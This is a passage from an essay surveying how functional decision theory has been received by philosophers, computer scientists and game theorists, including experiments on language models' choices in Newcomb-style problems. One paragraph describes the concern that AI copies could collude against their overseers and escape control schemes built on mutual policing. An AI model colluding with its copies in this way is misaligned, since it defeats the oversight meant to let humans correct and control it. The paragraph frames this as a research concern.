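The agent then judges what would follow from an impossible supposition by looking for reinterpretations of the words that would make it true and checking what else would be true under them. But there are vastly many reinterpretations, and only some are reasonable. Kocurek says that the context determines which ones count, and that the problem "in a sense" remains. He also suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which graphs bring them the most utility.

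If Kocurek is right, critics can't dismiss FDT just because its central supposition is impossible. They can still ask whether the predictor's forecast changes under that supposition, and a reinterpretation settles this only if there is already a reason to prefer it. He concludes that the problem is solvable but that the best solution is an open question. This is more encouraging for FDT than anything in Schwarz or MacAskill, though Kocurek himself would still take both boxes.

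### Similar ideas in academic philosophy

Philosophers had already reached some of the same verdicts with different arguments. John Leslie's 1991 paper in *Mind*, *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, imagines someone with a perfect double. If she kills a bird with a stone, she ensures that her double kills one too, although nothing passes between them. A reader of Schwarz's post who recommended the paper reports that Leslie called this relation "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky described a very similar relation between two calculators almost twenty years later.

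In May 2007, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about a decision procedure that Joshua Von Korff had described to him. An agent following it would take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion case. Gibbard and Harper had thought no rational agent could consistently make both choices. Rice couldn't tell from the post whether Von Korff ever wrote up the procedure.

Other philosophers came to similar ideas from puzzles with infinitely many choices. Suppose someone may eat any of infinitely many slices of an apple, but will suffer terribly if she eats infinitely many of them. One more slice can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she is better off eating any given slice, whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way about every slice, she eats them all and suffers. She would do better to choose a plan, such as eating the first thousand slices, and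 stick to it.

In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed puzzles of this sort and concluded that an ideally rational agent needs to be able to bind herself. Schwarz, one of FDT's sharpest critics, is "somewhat sympathetic" to this, and he mentions other cases where binding would help, such as games in which rational players do badly because they can't make credible threats or promises. He therefore accepts much of what motivated FDT, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what an agent should do if she hasn't bound herself. On his view, a hitchhiker who reaches the city without having bound herself has no reason to pay.

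Christopher Meacham compared the proposal in 2010 with the idea that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise. Schwarz reports that Meacham thought this idea clearly false, though Schwarz himself has endorsed it. The comparison is awkward for causal theorists who say that the buyer of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes got into trouble only because he couldn't toss a coin. If they accept that excuse, it's hard to see why they shouldn't also accept the excuse that he couldn't bind himself.

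Meacham also proposed a decision procedure, which MIRI's researchers have described as similar to Dai's. Both judge an act by the whole strategy it belongs to. This is the updateless half of FDT, and it doesn't require the other half, subjunctive dependence. An agent could choose among whole strategies and still consider only what each strategy would cause. She then wouldn't need a graph that includes her own algorithm or have to suppose anything impossible, but she would lose FDT's reason to cooperate with a twin.

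Philosophers who like some of FDT's verdicts can therefore get them from other theories, often with fewer drawbacks. According to the 2026 essay, academics have long known of ideas similar to FDT but have mostly given them up because the details are so hard to fill in.

### Why has FDT won so few philosophers over?

Style and venue partly explain why philosophers haven't adopted these theories. Until 2020, they would have had to look for them in forum posts and institute manuscripts. MIRI may have seen this as a problem, since Rice's list of events still to be added to the timeline includes an apparent attempt to hire a philosophy professor to write up TDT. But in 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, published a paper on FDT that avoided the examples philosophers found least convincing. If presentation had been the main obstacle, at least a few philosophers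 would probably have adopted the theory since then.

FDT's lack of an account of what depends on a decision has probably done more harm. Philosophers who work on decision theory like to prove results, and they can't prove much about a theory whose graphs someone has to draw by hand. The vagueness that Demski calls partly deliberate may suit a research programme, but it gives other people little to build on. Still, a full account wouldn't have satisfied Schwarz or MacAskill. They reject FDT for what it recommends in the blackmail and bomb cases, and everyone already agrees on what it recommends there.

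Those verdicts seem to be the greatest obstacle to acceptance, together with Schwarz's point that many specialists don't think their own theory is broken. A causal theorist who is content to take both boxes doesn't need a replacement for CDT. Someone who wants to take one box can follow EDT, which never recommends an option she knows is worse. FDT appeals mainly to people who find fault with both theories and are willing to leave $1,000 in a transparent box, and there may never have been many such people in philosophy departments.

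The dispute may also involve a misunderstanding about what the theories are for. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* describes the debate as an impasse between people who refuse to give up their intuitions, and suggests that the LessWrong theories may serve a different purpose from academic ones. Someone designing a machine wants to know which decision procedure to install, and a causal theorist can agree with Yudkowsky on much of that question, because CDT itself favours precommitting before a prediction is made.

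This would explain why FDT is popular among people who think about building machines and unpopular among people who think about rational choice. But it doesn't show that philosophers have misread the theory, because Yudkowsky and Soares subtitled their paper *A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality* and argue that people, not only machines, ought to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

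## What use have computer scientists and game theorists made of these ideas?

Few computer scientists have adopted FDT, although they design machines and might be expected to like it more than philosophers do. Some have translated it into their own notation to compare it with its rivals. Game theorists had reached similar ideas before Yudkowsky or Dai published theirs.

Topper, who ran the simulations of evolving populations, is the clearest adopter of FDT. He presents it as a standard for how agents should choose and wants to extend it to human problems. He argues pragmatically that philosophers could debate forever which theory uses the most sensible hypothetical worlds, but every theory is an attempt to maximise expected utility, so we should use whichever does this best until we find a better one. This won't persuade anyone who disagrees with him about what counts as doing best. None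 of the other researchers below argues that people or machines ought to follow FDT.

### A node for the decision rule

Matt MacDermott and Francesco Belardinelli of Imperial College London and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind put CDT, EDT and FDT into a single framework in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Their practical concern was that AI systems that cooperate with their copies might collude against the people overseeing them. Some proposals for controlling powerful AI systems rely on several systems policing one another, in the hope that they will settle into a Nash equilibrium of mutual defection, where no system can gain by changing only its own strategy. Cooperation between copies might let them escape that equilibrium.

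In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second node for its mechanism, which sets how probable the variable's values are, given its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. For Newcomb's problem, the graph has these arrows:

- from the decision rule to the decision;
- from the decision rule to the mechanism of the forecast, and from there to the forecast;
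- from the decision and the forecast to the agent's utility.

The decision rule replaces the vague "predisposition" in the usual CDT graph. All three kinds of agent can now use the same graph. An EDT agent conditions on her decision and a CDT agent sets it, which cuts the arrow from her rule, and they reach their usual answers. An FDT agent sets the decision rule instead:

EU(r) = E(U | do(decision rule = r))

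The change reaches her utility through both the decision and the forecast, so she takes one box.

MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as an updateless version of CDT that uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. Only the twin prisoner's dilemma needs the logical notion. Suppose the twins are programs on separate computers, and each computer compiles the same source code into instructions it can run. A physical intervention on one twin's rule changes only that twin's compiled instructions, whereas a logical intervention changes how the source code compiles everywhere, so it changes both twins.

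Separating the two changes gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

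Updateless CDT takes one box because the agent's rule physically influences the forecast. A causal theorist standing in front of the boxes will object that she can't now change the rule she had when the predictor examined her. The graph doesn't resolve this objection, because it represents the rule as a single node and doesn't show times.

The framework shows what each agent would have to find out. An EDT agent can watch similar people face the same problem and record how they do. A CDT agent needs an experiment that assigns acts to people at random, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. For an FDT agent, nobody can describe a suitable experiment even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues say that describing one would take something like a formal theory of logical causality, so the new notation doesn't solve FDT's problem with counterpossibles.

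MacDermott and colleagues also think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. An updateless EDT agent conditions on her rule instead of intervening on it, so she only needs records of what has happened to others. She seems to disagree with FDT only about problems like the smoking lesion, which many philosophers suspect are badly defined anyway. If MacDermott and colleagues are right, an engineer who likes FDT's verdicts has little reason to wait for a theory of logical causality.

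Their graphs also resolve a puzzle about transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor fills box B whenever he expects the agent to take one box, and the agent takes one box only if she sees that box B is empty. Any forecast he makes of her choice will be wrong, so he can't be reliable. Meacham avoided the problem by banning such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead require every forecast to depend on the agent's rule and not on her actual decision. The predictor can ask what she would do if she saw a full box, as in Drescher's version. He then correctly forecasts that this agent would take both, and leaves box B empty.

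A more recent formal treatment, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a new theory instead of FDT. In this "personal decision theory", an agent maximises the utility she would get according to her own subjective model of what would happen. The paper measures a theory's success by how well a population would do if someone made everyone in it follow that theory, for instance through education. This specifies exactly whose results count, which Yudkowsky and Soares never quite did. Under certain assumptions, personal decision theory does best on this measure.

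### The driver who can't remember

In 1997, twelve years before Dai's post, the game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. To get home from a bar, he has to take the second exit from the motorway. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

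He can't plan to take the second exit, because he won't know when he is there. If he always leaves at an exit he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But he can plan to leave it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

A UDT agent would reach the same answer. The driver's input is the same at both exits, so his procedure has a single output to choose, and that output controls what he does at each. He judges it by how the whole drive would go, as seen from the bar. (The output has to be an instruction to randomise, such as "continue with probability 2/3".)

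The puzzle begins when he gets to an exit and thinks again. A driver with this plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so three fifths of the exits he meets are first exits. Suppose he is therefore 60% sure that he is at the first, and chooses a new p for this exit and any that follow. From the first exit, p is worth 4p − 3p². From the second, it is worth 4 × (1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. The average is

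0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest when p is 1/3, so he now wants to leave twice as often as he had planned. But from the bar, the new plan is worth only 1. He is about to give up the best plan for a worse one, even though he has learned nothing unexpected.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry answered the puzzle the same year by pointing out that at any exit the driver controls only what he does there, so he should treat what he does at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he continues there with probability 2/3. Continuing now is then worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which averages 1.6 when weighted by his chance of being at each. Leaving now is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, which also averages 1.6. He therefore has no reason to change his plan, and 2/3 is the only probability for which this is true. This makes the puzzle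 a weaker argument for sticking to the view from the bar than it first seems.

So a driver who updates on reaching an exit and considers only what his present act will cause can still keep to the best plan. Planning in advance is simpler, but the case doesn't show that he has to be updateless.

### Programs that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz's work on program equilibrium (2004) is closer to the situations MIRI had in mind. Two people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by submitting programs, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. As in Soares and Fallenstein's example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

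Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and she gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching.

Cooperation between programs that can read each other resembles cooperation with a twin, but a causal theorist can accept it. The text a player submits physically affects what the other program does, so CDT recommends submitting the cooperative program if the other player has done so. In this setting, ordinary cause and effect provides much of what FDT gets from subjunctive dependence.

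The programs must match exactly, so an extra space in one of them is enough to produce mutual defection. There are also too many equilibria. Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can support any achievable result in which each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself, which here is 1. For example, one program could defect 40% of the time while the other always cooperates, with each defecting if the other's text isn't the expected one. The first player gets 2.4 on average and the second gets 1.2. The second player gains nothing by switching programs, because she would then get at most 1. Program equilibrium therefore doesn't settle who gets to make the demands, and TDT and UDT also leave this open when each side wants to commit first.

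*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Yudkowsky and four others, addressed the problem of exact matching. Its simplest program, FairBot, searches for a proof in arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different ways, and even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, which also led the program in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

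1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Each FairBot can then find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and P is true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. Arithmetic is strong enough to prove this too.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as arithmetic proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it. But it also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, when it could defect and get 3. The paper also describes a stricter program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators and still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

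Although the work came from people associated with MIRI, it isn't an argument for FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares published three years later. FairBot follows a fixed rule, without comparing its options or calculating what would happen if its output were different. A causal theorist who had to submit a program might well choose FairBot.

### Agents that learn

Most modern AI systems learn their decision rules instead of having programmers write them by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, keeps track of the rewards and comes to favour the acts that have brought the highest ones. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse, studies what happens to such programs when the rewards depend on the program's policy as well as on its acts.

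Suppose, for example, that a program chooses at random on each round, with an 80% chance of taking one box. The predictor knows this percentage but not what the next choice will be, so he fills box B on 80% of rounds. The box is then full equally often whichever choice the program makes, so one box pays $800,000 on average and two boxes pay $801,000. At every stage, the program's records correctly show that two boxes pay more, so it learns to take two boxes more often. The predictor then fills box B less often, and the program ends up with $1,000 a round.

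If the predictor could foresee each individual choice, one-boxing would have paid about a million in the records and two-boxing about a thousand, so the program would learn to take one box. The same learning method can therefore produce either behaviour, depending on what the predictor knows.

Bell and colleagues proved that a program that learns the values of its acts can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every act the program still takes is among the best, given that it follows that policy. This condition is close to Jeffrey's requirement. In some environments no ratifiable policy is the best one available, so the program can't learn the best policy however long it trains. In others it normally never settles on a policy. These results describe what learning programs will do and don't show that the programs ought to do something else.

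*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also discusses Newcomb's problem and argues that both CDT and EDT misrepresent the causal structure of the environment. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, but the paper proposes a different kind of agent, designed to do well in the worst case.

### How similar is similar enough?

FDT has no rule for how much an agent should infer from her own choice about the choice of someone who reasons only roughly as she does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, offer one for games where all the players have the same options and payoffs. They give each pair of players a similarity score, b, between 0 and 1. When a player considers changing her strategy, she assumes that the other player in the pair will make the same change with probability b and otherwise carry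 on as before. A strategy shared by all the players is an equilibrium if, on this assumption, no player would gain by changing it.

If b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players must choose the strategy that is best for them when everyone follows it, as Hofstadter's superrational players do. The payoffs from Tennenholtz's game show what happens for values in between. If both players are defecting, each gets 1, and a player considering cooperating expects 2b. If both are cooperating, each gets 2, and a player considering defecting expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3, or 3 − 2b. Cooperation is therefore stable when b is above one half, and defection is stable when b is below one half.

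With the same payoffs, Soares and Fallenstein's agent needs a 75% match before she cooperates. When their opponent fails to match her, he does the opposite of what she does, while Kundu and colleagues' opponent keeps doing what he was doing before. So an agent who knows only that someone is "60% similar" to her doesn't know enough to choose.

The same method can be applied to Yudkowsky and Soares's ten voters, who each get $1,000,000 if all ten make the $1,000 trip to vote. Suppose nobody intends to vote and each pair has a similarity of 95%. A voter who considers going expects all nine others to join her with probability 0.95⁹, about 63%, so her expected gain from going is roughly $629,000 after the cost of the trip. Even at 50% similarity, her expected gain is about $950. Whoever applies the method still has to supply the similarity scores.

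Kundu and colleagues are mainly interested in whether their equilibrium describes how language models behave. They connect the reasoning with EDT, which they think suits AI agents better than the usual assumption that players choose independently. They mention FDT only in a footnote and don't present any of this as a defence of it.

Researchers told nine models how similar their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma was, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once the score reached a level between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less at higher scores and never at 100%. The models' written reasoning mostly appealed to their own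 payoffs, so they don't seem to have been cooperating out of kindness. They may not have considered the evidence very carefully either, since the Gemini and Claude models still responded to the scores when these were only random noise.

### Which theory do language models favour?

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset for testing language models' views on these problems. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about which choice a model favours. Random guessing scores 40% on the first set. Models that understood the theories better tended to favour EDT over CDT. In an informal 2025 test, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, all the models took one box but none cited FDT. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, from early 2026, reports that seven models took one box and that the six willing to answer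 the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke. Both choices fit FDT. But when the prize in box B fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001, only two models switched to taking both boxes, although EDT and FDT both recommend switching if the predictor is right 99% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 confirms the link between understanding the theories and favouring EDT, and covers 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory recommends. In 90 it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose their answer 10 times. Anthropic suggests that the model may really be leaning towards FDT, but had no expert labels for what FDT recommends. In one transcript, the model recognised XOR blackmail from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted which answer the question expected,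 so it may partly have been repeating what it had read. Results from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, give less support to a trend towards FDT. Emery Cooper counted 17 questions on which it didn't fully agree with EDT, and thought that FDT and EDT gave the same answer on 13 of them.
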